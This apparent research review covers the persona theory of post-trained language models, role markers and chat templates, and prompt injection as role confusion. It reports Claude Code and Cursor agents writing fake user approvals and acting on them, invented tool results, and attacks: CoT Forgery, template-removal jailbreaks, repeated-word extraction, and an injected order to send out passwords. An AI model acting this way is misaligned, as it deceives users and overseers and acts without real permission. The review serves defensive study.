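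In its strictest form, this amounts to an update of the first factor in the equation. For training examples $(x_i, y_i)$,

$$P_{\text{new}}(z \mid x) \;\propto\; P(z \mid x)\prod_i P(y_i \mid x_i, z)$$

while $P(y \mid x, z)$ stays as pretraining left it. To take invented numbers, suppose a model starts with odds of 100 to 1 that the assistant is well-meaning rather than malicious. Developers then train it on answers that slip security holes into code, and each such answer is three times as likely from a malicious assistant. Five of them multiply the odds by 243, so malice becomes the better guess, at 2.4 to 1.

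Marks and colleagues cite a well-known experiment of this kind, in which training on insecure code led a model to express a wish to harm people. The theory can explain this result after the fact, but it could probably have explained the opposite finding too, because most insecure code comes from careless programmers. A follow-up provides stronger evidence. When the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, the model learned from the same kind of answers but did not become broadly malicious. The theory accounts for this because a well-meaning assistant would also write insecure code on request, so the answers are no longer evidence of malice. If training simply strengthened whatever the model wrote, the wording of the request shouldn't matter so much.

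The theory is compatible with post-training teaching the model new skills, such as Anthropic's syntax for calling tools, which no persona from pretraining could know. Marks and colleagues describe this as the model learning that the assistant knows the syntax. The theory also does not require the model to stay in character all the time.

### A message that looks like code

In their example of a model leaving its character, Claude Opus 4.5 received a message that consisted only of "{prompt}". In Python, a name in curly brackets can be a placeholder that the program replaces with text when it runs. A helpful assistant would probably point out that somebody had forgotten to fill it in. Claude instead wrote the quotation marks that end a Python string, a call to Anthropic's API, a line that returns the answer, and many more lines of the same program.

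Marks and colleagues think Claude was continuing a code script. Anthropic's standard format labels the two speakers "Human" and "Assistant". A program that calls Claude may contain the same labels inside a string, with a placeholder for the user's words. The text that reached the model could therefore have been either a chat with a strange message or an ordinary piece of code.

Invented numbers show how the message could win. Let $t$ be the template and $m$ the message. Suppose the template alone makes a real chat 1,000 times as likely as a script, and that this particular message is 20,000 times as likely in a script as in a chat. Then

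$$\frac{P(\text{script} \mid t, m)}{P(\text{chat} \mid t, m)} = \frac{P(\text{script} \mid t)}{P(\text{chat} \mid t)} \times \frac{P(m \mid t, \text{script})}{P(m \mid t, \text{chat})} = \frac{1}{1000} \times 20{,}000 = 20$$

The odds of a chat have fallen from 1,000:1 to 1:20, so the probability of a script is now 20/21. If scripts always continue with code and chats never do, the model will write code about 95% of the time. An ordinary question raises the odds of a chat instead. If the question about autumn leaves is 50 times as likely in a chat as in a script, the odds rise from 1,000:1 to 50,000:1.

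By the same arithmetic, developers could make the mistake rarer in two ways. They could use a reserved token in the template, which might raise the template's odds to a million to one because such a token hardly ever appears in scripts. After the placeholder, the odds would still be 50 to 1 in favour of a chat, and code would follow about 2% of the time. They could also include bare placeholders in the post-training dialogues, which would teach the model that real users sometimes send them and so shrink the factor of 20,000. Neither change would rule the mistake out, because on this view a marker is at most strong evidence that the text is a chat.

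This is one response to one message, and Marks and colleagues offer their explanation as an interpretation. Post-training may have included too few messages like this one, so the network may have reverted to patterns from pretraining without estimating which kind of document it was continuing. An experimenter could test this by gradually adding words that make the message more likely to be part of a chat. If the model is estimating the kind of document, the share of replies that contain code should fall roughly as the equation predicts.

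### Looking for the character inside the network

Researchers have also looked for personas in the models' internal activity. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, with five system prompts per role. They averaged each model's activity over its answers in a role to get a vector for that role. In all three models, these vectors varied most along a direction with bards and ghosts towards one end and consultants and evaluators towards the other. Each model's default persona lay almost at the consultants' end.

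The Assistant Axis is a closely related direction that runs from the average of all the roles to the default persona. Lu and colleagues found that pushing the models' activations away from the assistant end of this axis made the models more likely to become another character completely, and pushing harder often produced a mystical, theatrical style.

The main directions were nearly the same in the base version of Gemma 2 27B as in the post-trained version. But the base model was processing answers written by the post-trained model, so the match shows that it represents the differences between these characters in text it is given, not that it would write as an assistant on its own. The steering results are better evidence because they measure what base models write. Steering these models towards the assistant end made them more likely to write as helpful human types, such as consultants and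 coaches.

A model's persona can also shift along the axis while the role markers stay the same. Coding and other practical tasks kept the models near the assistant end. Conversations with distressed users, or about the model's own nature, moved them away from it and made harmful or bizarre replies more likely. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to their usual persona, which fits the idea that the rest of the text can weaken the assistant marker's influence.

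If post-training mainly selects from what pretraining already produced, a base model should also help explain what an assistant does. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) tests this with assistants that have a hidden instruction, such as to love owls and express that love in every response. The main finding, stated in the title, supports the theory.

Other work makes the assistant look less like one character among many. *Many Are My Names* (2026) breaks the activity of post-trained models into features, patterns that each tend to stand for one recognizable thing. It finds that some of the assistant's features stay active when a model plays another role. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) starts from the finding that some post-trained models can recognize text they wrote earlier, while base models can't. The paper attributes this ability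 to the assistant persona and concludes that the network's internal representations set this persona apart from the rest.

### Why conditioning is not the whole story

In the strict form of the theory, fine-tuning only reweights hypotheses that the base model already had. Marks and colleagues consider this somewhat too strong, because some features appear only in post-trained models. They cite a comparison by Minder and colleagues in which such features made up less than 1% of the total. These features often concern refusals, false information or questions about the model's emotions, and some respond to particular tokens in the chat template.

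The features for template tokens matter most here. In a base model, $P(z \mid x)$ does not link a reserved token to a chat until post-training creates that link, which fits Zhan and colleagues' results on base models. The model may well draw the assistant's manner and knowledge from pretraining, but it has to learn from scratch which token marks the assistant's turn.

A share below 1% doesn't show how much these features matter, because a handful of them could determine whose turn it is. The true share may also be higher. Marks and colleagues warn that features from pretraining may be easier to interpret, in which case current methods would overrepresent them. They also cite mixed evidence on how much post-training can teach. In one study, language models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, but in another, small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch.

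### Who, if anyone, is behind the character

Even if the assistant is a character, something else in the network might have aims of its own. Marks and colleagues describe a range of possibilities, including the operating system reading, in which the network is a neutral engine that runs the character and any goals belong to the character. In this reading, post-training may add simple mechanisms, such as a filter that keeps sexual content out of every document, but it doesn't add a new agent.

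In the router reading, post-training adds a mechanism that chooses which character to write. Suppose developers train a model to answer knowledgeably but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to write a character who lies, or it could learn to switch characters whenever the Olympics come up, from one whose knowledge runs to 2025 to one whose knowledge stops in 2020. Users would then be misled even though neither character lied. Such a mechanism could also respond to role markers.

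In the masked agent reading, which goes furthest, the network has its own goals, possibly alien ones, and plays the assistant because doing so serves those goals. Marks and colleagues call such an agent a shoggoth, after the tentacled monster in a popular internet meme.

Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour without a persona, since networks have learned to play superhuman Go with no human games to imitate. But Marks and colleagues expect such behaviour in language models to come mostly from personas. Pretraining has already taught these models to predict how all sorts of people pursue their goals, and adapting that ability is easier than building a new one. This argument weakens as post-training grows, and Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a summary for general readers, lists this among the theory's open questions.

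The readings differ most clearly in what they predict for text without the chat format.

| Reading | Prediction when the chat format is absent |
|---|---|
| Operating system, strict form | The model writes what a base model would. The assistant's preferences show up only where the assistant is speaking. |
| Operating system with extras | The text is mostly like a base model's, but filters or traits of the assistant can appear in any document. |
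| Router | The text always resembles some character or kind of document. The choice rests on shortcuts learned from chats, so it may be odd when the input is unfamiliar. |
| Masked agent | The agent keeps its goals, so text in any format may serve them. |

*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) derives the strict prediction from the masked loss of post-training, which should confine a preference for harmless tasks to the assistant's turns. Marks and colleagues have observations on both sides. For example, Claude continued a request for a poem as part of a data file when the request came without chat formatting, but in a coin-flip test, Claude's preferences affected words in the user's turn. They don't think these observations decide between the readings. The coin flips count against the strict operating system reading, but a looser version can explain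 them as traits of the assistant leaking into other speakers. That version predicts less about what a model will write outside a chat as it allows more leakage.

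## What models write when the chat format is missing or breaks down

Under the strict operating system reading, the assistant persona appears only in the assistant's turns in a chat. Researchers have tested this by removing the chat format and by having models write other speakers' lines. Some evidence also comes from chats in which an assistant accidentally wrote the user's next message.

### Text with no chat format

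Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without any role markers. Claude continued the request as a string stored in somebody's file rather than writing a poem. It closed a quotation and a series of brackets, then produced the block of settings that ends a Jupyter notebook (a file that holds code and text together), including a Python version number. This is a reasonable continuation, because a bare request like this probably appears on the web more often among example prompts than above an actual poem. In the experience of Marks and colleagues, such completions look very similar to a base model's.

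Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think about?*, collected 256,000 samples from 16 open, post-trained models. They used no chat template and started each sample with one of 36 openings that suggest no topic, such as "Actually," or "Let's break this down." The models wrote stories, exam questions, sermons, code and much else. When Kwon and Zou put such an opening inside the template, the models often asked what the user wanted.

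The mix of topics varied by developer. Programming and mathematics made up 51.7% of the output from gpt-oss and 22.7% from the Qwen models. Llama's largest category was literature, at 9.1%. DeepSeek's models wrote religious text 4.6% of the time, while gpt-oss almost never did.

Some of this output may reflect post-training. One gpt-oss sample reads much like a chain of thought, with an attempt to recall a programming contest problem, a discussion of another method, and a plan. When Qwen models repeated a phrase over and over, it was often a conversational one such as "let me know". But Kwon and Zou tested no base models, so the developers' choice of pretraining documents could also explain the differences between models. They suspect that Qwen often produces multiple-choice questions because its training data included exams.

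*Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) covers the reverse case, in which open models prompted with the chat template produced text that resembled their post-training data. The template therefore strongly influences which part of its training a model draws on, which would be hard to explain if post-training had turned the whole network into an assistant.

### When repetition drowns out the format

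The chat format can also stop shaping the output while all its markers are still in place. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It did so for a while, then drifted into other text, most of it nonsense but a small fraction copied word for word from the training data. According to *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), a thesis that includes this work, the usual extraction method had made ChatGPT appear to have memorized 50 times less than other models. With the repeated-word prompt, ChatGPT produced more memorized text than any other model in the study, for about $200 worth of queries. Post-training had made the memorized text harder to extract but had not removed it.

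Nasr and colleagues could offer only an intuitive explanation. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, found a mechanism in open models, mainly Llama 2. It starts with the way attention divides its weight among earlier tokens. Suppose the string has $k$ tokens of ordinary text, followed by $n$ copies of one word. If $s_i$ is the score that attention gives to token $i$ of the ordinary text and $s$ is the score of each copy, then the ordinary text receives this share of the weight:

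$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} e^{s_i}}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} e^{s_i} + n\,e^{s}}$$

If all the attention scores are equal, 50 tokens of ordinary text get half the weight after 50 copies of a repeated word and 5% after 950. Real scores also depend on position, but this simplified case shows the trend. In a chat, the ordinary text includes the system message, the user's request and the role markers. Yona and colleagues prove that, as the copies accumulate, the network's state at the last one approaches the state it would have if that word were the entire input. They compared a single word with 500 copies of it after a short prefix, and found that Llama 2's first attention layer already treated the two almost identically.

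A second effect makes this worse. Language models typically give the first token of a text far more attention than its content warrants, a pattern known as an attention sink, which seems to help them write fluently. In the models that Yona and colleagues studied, the first attention layer marks the opening token, and a neuron in a later layer then greatly enlarges that token's vector. The first layer can't distinguish a long run of one word from an opening token, so the copies get enlarged too and draw attention away from everything else. Switching off the neurons responsible greatly reduced the enlargement. A correction aimed at this mechanism stopped the drift without harming the model's other abilities.

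Losing the context doesn't by itself explain why a model recites its training data. *Retracing the Past* (2025) links the recitation to sustained high uncertainty, in which the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. The paper claims that this state makes memorized text more likely, not that it always produces it.

Marks and colleagues describe the ChatGPT result as the assistant persona breaking down, after which the network goes back to producing plausible text in no particular voice. The mechanism in Llama 2 suggests a less psychological explanation, though nobody outside OpenAI can check whether ChatGPT worked the same way. When Claude answered "{prompt}" with code, the message may have outweighed the template as evidence about the kind of document. In the repetition case, the template gradually lost almost all its effect on the model's predictions, so the model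 needn't have inferred that it was no longer in a chat.

### Refusals when parts of the template are missing

Assistants learn to refuse dangerous requests almost entirely in chat format, so they may not refuse them outside it. In 2024, Lyu and colleagues found that models keep more of their safe behaviour through further training if developers leave safety instructions out of the prompt during that training and add them when the model is in use. The same year, Jiang and colleagues pointed out in ChatBug that the model has to follow the chat template but users don't, and that a user who departs from it can get answers the model would otherwise refuse.

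Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, examined the parts of the chat template separately. They gave three small post-trained models harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark, and had another model judge whether each reply complied. The table shows the percentage of requests the models complied with before any further training.

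| What the model received | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full chat template | 12.2 | 11.6 | 17.7 |
| No tokens for the start of the text or the end of a turn | 16.4 | 15.7 | 32.4 |
| No role markers | 22.3 | 17.8 | 48.8 |
| The request alone | 35.7 | 14.5 | 32.1 |

Every removal made the models comply more often, but even without any template they failed to comply with about two thirds of the requests or more. Their refusals therefore depended only partly on the format. Some of the failures without a template may not be refusals, though. A model that receives a bare request may continue it as a list of similar requests, or as notebook settings, and the judge would presumably count that as safe. This could be why Gemma and Qwen look safer with no template than with one that lacks only its role markers.

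In the main experiment, Budathoki and colleagues used distillation, training the three small models, or "students", to imitate larger ones on about 15,000 harmless instructions and answers, either in the chat template or as plain text. They then tested the students in both formats. The next table gives the change in compliance, in percentage points, on SORRY-Bench, a second set of harmful requests. Each change is relative to the same model in the same test format before distillation.

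| Student | Trained with template, tested with it | Trained with template, tested without | Trained without template, tested with it | Trained without template, tested without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | +4.1 | +19.2 | +0.6 | +15.5 |
| Gemma | +35.3 | +51.6 | +3.1 | +21.1 |
| Qwen | +4.7 | +9.2 | −1.4 | +12.7 |

Training in plain text weakened the students' refusals in plain text and left their behaviour in chats nearly unchanged. But training inside the chat template weakened refusals outside it as well, so the format only partly separated the two settings. Results on HarmBench were similar for Gemma and Qwen, but plain-text training raised Llama's compliance by 17.6 points in chats and slightly lowered it in plain text.

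Budathoki and colleagues also looked in the students for the direction in the network's activity that best separates harmful requests from harmless ones. After training in plain text, this direction had a cosine similarity of 0.97 to 0.99 with the original. After training in the template, the similarity was 0.75 for Llama and about 0.54 for the other two models. They suggest that the models had learned to associate role markers with refusing, and that training on thousands of compliant answers after the same markers weakened this association.

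If so, removing the right marker should remove the damage. But when the HarmBench ablations were repeated on the distilled students, no single component consistently explained the loss. Removing role markers lowered the compliance rate of the Llama student trained in the template from 39.8% to 24.8%, perhaps because the markers had become a cue to comply. The same change raised compliance in the corresponding Gemma student from 19.6% to 26.0% and in the Qwen student from 30.8% to 45.8%. Removing the tokens for the start of the text and the end of a turn still left all three students 6 to 9 points less safe than the originals under the same conditions. The models seem to have learned to respond to the template as a whole, each in a different way. All three are small, however, and larger models may depend less on the exact format.

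### Messages that no user wrote

Other breakdowns happen in normal use, with the full template in place. In January 2026, the programmer Gareth Dwyer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to preview an article and list its five worst errors. Dwyer's *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code* reports that Claude found five real typos, wrote, "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy," and then published the article with the typos in it. When Dwyer asked about this, Claude attributed the message to Dwyer. In another session, Claude wrote a question about whether to continue a search for flights, answered it with "That's enough, thanks!", and added that it would check the missing routes by hand.

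*Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how two users left Claude Code to monitor the training of other models. Between checks, it sometimes wrote a message that began with "Human:" and then acted on it. Some of these messages were instructions to change how it did the monitoring, and it followed them. The post reports this behavior in both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

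Here the model first writes a line that belongs to the user, which is raw text continuation in the form of a dialogue. This error is easy to explain, since a user turn normally comes next. The model then obeys that line. This second error is role confusion, and it is more surprising because the model has just written the order itself.

Dwyer at first blamed the surrounding software, which seemed to be labelling the model's internal messages as the user's. That would explain why Claude so confidently attributed the message to Dwyer. In an April update to *Claude mixes up who said what* (2026), Dwyer was less certain, after readers reported similar problems with other interfaces and models, including ChatGPT. The problem also seemed more common in conversations that had nearly filled the model's context window, the maximum length of text it can take in.

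Reports from other products make it unlikely that Claude Code's software is the only cause. In May, Opus 4.7 offered several options to a user of Cursor, a code editor with its own agent. Before the user answered, a message appeared that chose option B, and the agent acted on it. As quoted in *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript* (2026), the message started with "Human:" and included a date, a time and tags around the supposed request. In Bolt, a service that builds websites with AI, Opus 4.7 also sometimes produced system-style comments about whether harmless code was malicious. Bolt called this a formatting issue in the model's output.

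Google's models have also written the user's turn. In *Geimni 2.0 Pro Experimental Generating next User Prompt*, a user of Google's developer forum describes asking Gemini about a document without supplying it. Gemini answered, then wrote the user's next message, including an invented document. Another user reported that instructing the model not to simulate the user's prompts helped somewhat.

There is also evidence that the software could be at fault. Anthropic has fixed a fault in Claude Code that treated scheduled tasks and automatic signals from other programs as if someone had typed them. Such a message could approve an action that was waiting for the user's permission. This fault would produce false approvals even with a perfect model, but it would not make the model write a chatty reply about flights.

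Claude Code's format may also make it harder for the model to tell when a human is speaking, because the "user" role can mark text that no person wrote. *F 002 claude user role is not human* (2026), an analysis of one user's history, found that 86.7% of the entries with that role were not plausibly written by a person. Most of the entries were tool results, reminders and other text that the software had inserted.

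The closest Anthropic has come to an explanation is a line in the release notes for a version of Claude Code released around 7 or 8 July, according to Collab365's *Claude Code blocks agents from wrecking session files and running blind deletes* (2026). Notifications about background tasks now include a statement that nobody has typed anything. Anthropic says this stops Claude Code from acting on "fabricated in-transcript approvals". The word "fabricated" suggests that the model wrote the approvals, but the notes don't specify where they came from.

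The fix matches one of the cases reported on LessWrong. Claude had asked whether it should commit some changes (save them to the project's history). A notice then arrived that a background task had finished. "Yes, please commit" appeared next, followed by further instructions, and Claude began to carry them out before the user interrupted. In most transcripts, a question like Claude's is followed by the user's answer. If a notification causes the software to run the model again, that answer may still be the most likely next text. A sentence saying that nobody has replied should make it less likely. On this account, the model wrote the false approval because the software had created a situation in which it was plausible text.

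A log of the tokens the model produced would settle any case. If the false message is in the log, the model wrote it, and otherwise the software inserted or mislabelled it. None of these reports includes such a log. They also all come from people who noticed something odd, so they can't show how often it happens. Complaints continued after Opus 4.7. A user-run tracker, *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (2026), lists complaints that the newer model invented tool output and, in one case, a user instruction after part of a batch of tool calls had been cancelled.

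One reader of the LessWrong post worried that a model could invent a user who permits a shortcut, such as skipping a failing test, so that it could cheat without disobeying. The known cases don't establish that motive. Claude's invented users have approved risky actions, but one also cancelled a search that the real user wanted.

### The assistant's preferences in other people's lines

Researchers can also make a model write the user's turn. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026), in *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, had 11 open models answer a question, then added the marker for a user turn and let the same model continue. Another model judged whether the new user turn reacted to what the assistant had said, and its verdicts agreed fairly well with those of human annotators.

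When the software always picked the most probable token, the largest Qwen3.5 model and its smaller relatives almost never produced a plausible user turn after answering a school mathematics problem, even though the largest solved 96.8% of the set. Most often, the models repeated the original question, wrote plans for answering it, or carried on as the assistant. Repeating the question requires no knowledge of how people behave, because exactly that text followed the previous user marker. Carrying on as the assistant is harder to explain if the markers confine the persona to its own turns.

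Human-like turns became more common when sampling was more random. For Qwen3.5-27B, the rate on the mathematics problems rose from 0% to 22%. The larger gpt-oss model stayed at 0.1%, although the smaller one reached 47% on a set of science questions. The models also did better when the assistant's answer gave the user something to react to. When an answer was cut off, for instance, GLM-4.7 wrote "Complete your answer." So the models have some ability to predict what a user would say, but such a turn often isn't their most likely continuation.

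Shekkizhar and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-2B to be a better partner in long conversations. The training targeted only the assistant's turns, but the user turns that the model wrote became more realistic. This confirms, at least in one small model, that training on the assistant's words can change what a model writes for other speakers.

A test by Marks and colleagues suggests that such changes can carry the assistant's preferences with them. They wrote a user message offering Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip. If the coin landed heads, Claude would work out the odds of rolling a seven with two dice, one of its favourite tasks, and if it landed tails, Claude would help poison a city's water supply, one of its least favourite. The message broke off just before the result, and Claude continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%.

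A preference for the word "heads" can't explain this. Marks and colleagues combined five tasks that Claude likes with five that it dislikes, and ran every pair both ways round, with each task assigned once to heads and once to tails. That made 50 versions. They counted only the probability of the two possible results:

$$P(\text{preferred}) = \frac{p_{\text{preferred}}}{p_{\text{preferred}} + p_{\text{other}}}$$

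In the example, this is 0.88/0.89, or about 99%. In many of the versions, Sonnet 4.5 favoured the result that led to the task it preferred, while its base model typically gave each result about 50%, as expected for a fair coin. The effect therefore cannot be explained just by ordinary documents favouring happy outcomes. Something in post-training made the model worse at predicting a coin flip, even though the line reporting the result was not the assistant's.

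Marks and colleagues also tried text with no speakers. They gave Sonnet 4.5 the beginning of a document that promised instructions for making a biological weapon. Claude immediately changed the subject every time, whereas a pure text predictor would have continued the document. The researchers don't report running the same test on the base model, so the result is weaker evidence about post-training than the coin flips. It does show that at least one strong aversion persists without the chat format.

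One proposed explanation is persona leakage, in which post-training strengthens the assistant's traits in everything the network writes, or in all its characters, and not only in the assistant's own lines. A second is that the model has learned to expect stories in which events go the way the assistant would like. In that case, the coin lands on heads because the story is pleasant, and the imaginary user has no preference. A third is that the network itself has acquired the preferences. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter could put the coin flip in a novel or a news report with no assistant in it, and could vary whether the outcome matters to an AI or only to the people in the text. If the effect is strongest where an assistant would have to do the task, that would count against a general expectation of pleasant outcomes.

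The small models in the distillation study became more willing to help with harmful requests once the template was gone, whereas Claude still refused to describe biological weapons. This may be because traits depend less on the format when post-training has instilled them more strongly. Claude's refusal is probably among its most heavily trained behaviours, while HarmBench and SORRY-Bench contain many milder requests. This explanation is a guess, because the models also differ greatly in size and training.

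The chat format strongly influences what kind of text a model writes and who seems to be speaking, but that influence can fade or fail while the markers are still there. Some of the assistant's preferences also affect whatever the network writes, which is why the base model and the post-trained model gave different odds for the coin. Post-training did not turn the whole network into the assistant, however, since a request for a poem did not always produce one. A developer therefore can't assume that a model will behave like a base model outside the chat format, or that everything it writes inside an assistant turn will be in the assistant's voice.

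## Whether models identify the speaker by marker or by style

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)*, treat Claude Code's invented user messages as one example of role confusion. In their view, a model infers who is speaking from several cues, including how the text sounds, where it appears and what it is presented as. The role marker is only one cue, and often a weak one. A model can therefore mistake an order on a web page for the user's if it sounds like something a user would write.

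In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye and colleagues looked at the network's internal states because behaviour alone can't show whether a model has misidentified the source of an instruction. A model that obeys an instruction planted in a web page produces the same output whether it mistook the instruction for the user's or registered that it came from the page and obeyed anyway.

### Training probes on text with no speaker

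A linear probe is a small classifier that tries to read something off the vector that the network holds for a token at a given layer. For a vector $h$ and a role $r$, it computes

$$P(r \mid h) = \frac{e^{\,w_r \cdot h + b_r}}{\sum_{r'} e^{\,w_{r'} \cdot h + b_{r'}}}$$

where $w_r$ and $b_r$ are the only things it learns. The language model stays as it was. The probe can do little more than add up the entries of the vector with different weights, so if it succeeds, the information was already there in a simple form.

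A probe trained on real chats could learn to recognize style and ignore the markers, because text between user markers also sounds like a user and text between reasoning markers sounds like reasoning. Ye and colleagues therefore took 250 passages of ordinary web text and made five versions of each, using system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool markers in turn, which gave 1,250 sequences per model. The words "Beginners BBQ Class!" might appear in all five, so the probe could distinguish the versions only by the markers' effect on the surrounding states.

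They also discarded the states at the markers and padded the sequences with random text so that the probe couldn't infer a passage's role from its position. They accepted a probe only if it did well on new web text and also recognized the roles in real conversations, which were not in its training data. The probe gives each token a score, such as the probability that the token stands between reasoning markers. The paper calls this probability "CoTness", after chain of thought. This report calls it the "reasoning score" and names the other scores the same way, such as "user score".

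### One conversation under three sets of markers

The first test used a short chat about growing tomatoes, in which gpt-oss-20b had written the reasoning and the answers. Ye and colleagues ran the text through the model three times, once with the correct markers, once with no markers, and once with everything inside a single user message. The table gives the average score, in percent, of each kind of text for its original role.

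| Text that sounds like | Correct markers | No markers | All inside user markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| the model's reasoning | 85 | 83 | 85 |
| the assistant's answers | 96 | 92 | 92 |
| the user | 74 | 75 | 82 |

In the last column, the reasoning has a user score of only 2%, although it is marked as user text. The middle column is stranger because the score stays high without any markers, even though Ye and colleagues trained the probe to detect only the effect of markers. This can happen only if the style of the text moves the network's state in the same direction as the markers do.

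A single chat about tomatoes is weak evidence, so the researchers repeated the test on 200 real conversations with four open models. This time they put the whole conversation inside tool markers, as when an agent has just fetched a web page that contains an instruction. The figures are for text that users wrote, rounded to whole percentages.

| Model | User score, user markers | User score, tool markers | Tool score, tool markers |
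|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 100 | 88 | 9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88 | 85 | 10 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88 | 79 | 18 |
| Qwen3-30B | 84 | 76 | 20 |

If models identified the speaker by marker, the second column of figures would be near 0 and the third near 100. Tool markers had even less effect on text in the assistant's style, which still received assistant scores of 85% to 98%. The pattern appeared in the early layers and persisted through the later ones.

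### From the score to what the model does

Ye and colleagues first tested whether the model's behaviour follows the score by using an attack they call CoT Forgery, in which a request includes text that imitates the model's own chain of thought and concludes that the request is permissible. On 313 harmful requests, six OpenAI models complied 0% to 4% of the time without the forgery and 60% of the time, on average, with it. The GPT-5 models complied least with the forged requests, at 17% to 52%. The tested models dated from late 2025, and by June 2026, according to the write-up, the leading closed models could mostly resist the forgery.

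The success of a forgery depended heavily on its wording and hardly at all on the quality of its argument. Forgeries that gave transparently absurd reasons for complying succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for those that gave plausible ones. When Ye and colleagues had another language model rephrase each forgery to keep the argument but remove the characteristic turns of phrase, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Replacing a single two-word phrase lowered it by 19%.

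The probes gave matching results on gpt-oss-20b. The forged passages had an average reasoning score of 79%, compared with 68% for the model's real reasoning, perhaps because an imitation contains more of the mannerisms. Rephrasing lowered the score to 29%, and the probes then mostly classified the text as the user's. When Ye and colleagues sorted all 626 attempts by reasoning score, the lowest group succeeded 9% of the time and the highest group 90%.

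That last comparison is less informative than it looks because it pools the original forgeries with the rephrased ones, which differ sharply in both score and success. Much of the rise from 9% to 90% may therefore repeat the difference between 61% and 10%. Style clearly affects obedience here, but it is unclear whether it does so by changing the role that the network assigns to the text.

A test with ordinary prompt injections comes closer to answering the question. An agent running gpt-oss-20b had to summarize a Wikipedia article that contained an order to send a file of passwords to an outside server. Ye and colleagues kept the order the same and wrote 212 versions of the text around it. Some versions stated that a user, a tool or the assistant had written the order, some used message headers from other models' chat templates, and some surrounded the order with irrelevant text. The researchers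 ran 1,000 trials and measured the user score on the words of the order alone. The agent obeyed 2% of the time in the group with the lowest scores and 70% of the time in the group with the highest.

Claiming to be the user helped. Only 24% of the versions made that claim, but they took every place in the top 5% by user score. The score also predicted success among versions that claimed the same role. Writing $U$ for the user score, on a scale from 0 to 1, the fitted relationship is

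$$\ln\frac{P(\text{obeys})}{1-P(\text{obeys})} = -2.16 + 6.01\,U + 0.84\,[\text{claims user}] - 0.64\,[\text{claims tool}]$$

where each bracket is 1 if the version makes that claim and 0 otherwise. Take a version that attributes the order to the assistant, so that both brackets are 0. If its user score is 0.1, the predicted chance of obedience is 17%, and if its score is 0.5, it is 70%. Since the order and the claimed role are the same in both cases, the score must be picking up something beyond the claim itself. It is still a correlation, though, and a framing that raises the user score could be changing other things in the network too.

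### Position and the authority of the system message

Position seems to be the decisive cue for the system role. Ye and colleagues took 200 conversations, removed all the markers, shuffled the turns and measured the system score of each token on gpt-oss-20b. The score was close to 100% at the very beginning of the string, regardless of the content, and fell steadily from there. When they inserted the model's standard system message, with its proper markers, about 100 tokens in, its system score was around 5%, much like that of the unmarked text just before it. Even when a system message was in its usual place, the score fell quickly over the course of the message.

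The probe can't have learned this from its own training, where position was unrelated to role, so it must come from the model. This is probably because gpt-oss always receives its system message first, so during post-training the message's position identified it as reliably as the markers did. Researchers who study fine-tuning had already suspected this kind of shortcut. The finding would help explain why models follow long system messages less closely towards the end, and why swapping text between the system and user roles often doesn't change the output.

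In this experiment, Ye and colleagues measured only the score, not whether the model obeyed a system message that came late in the conversation. They also tested only one model, and they warn that developers train the system role in very different ways. A model trained on conversations with later system messages, which Anthropic now permits, might rely less on position.

### What a probe can miss

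Ye and colleagues conclude that the boundary between roles "does not exist in latent space", meaning in the network's internal states. Their own agent tests give some reason to doubt this. In a separate set of 100 attacks, ordinary injections succeeded 26% of the time against gpt-oss-20b, but only 0% to 2% of the time against the other models. Those models included gpt-oss-120b, which gives user-style text a user score of 85% inside tool markers. If it treats such text as the user's, it is unclear why it nearly always ignores the injected order.

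One explanation for why models do well on fixed tests is that they memorize known attacks. A request to upload a file of passwords looks like a well-known attack, so a model can learn to refuse it without identifying who is asking. This defence fails when an attacker finds a new phrasing, as skilled attackers do with models that pass these tests.

But the network might also represent the true source in a way that the probe doesn't detect. Suppose it keeps two signals about each passage, one that depends only on the markers and one that depends on both markers and style. Both signals reveal the markers on neutral web text, so training a probe on such text wouldn't favor the first. On text with a strong style, the second could then dominate the probe's output even while the first remained correct. The experiments show that a mixed signal exists, but they can't rule out another that depends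 only on the markers.

There is some evidence that models can represent whether a command is an order or merely material, even when the command's own style gives no help. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, tested two smaller models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The user either asked the model to carry out "Calculate 24 plus 76" or asked it to summarize a note containing those words. A linear probe could tell the two cases apart even when the test reversed the link between quotation marks and role in its training data. For a pair with one example of each kind, the probe would rank them correctly about 92% of the time, while a classifier using only surface features such as length and punctuation did no better than guessing. The result is only loosely comparable to that of Ye and colleagues, because both versions were user messages with the same role markers, and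 the difference was in what an honest user had asked for.

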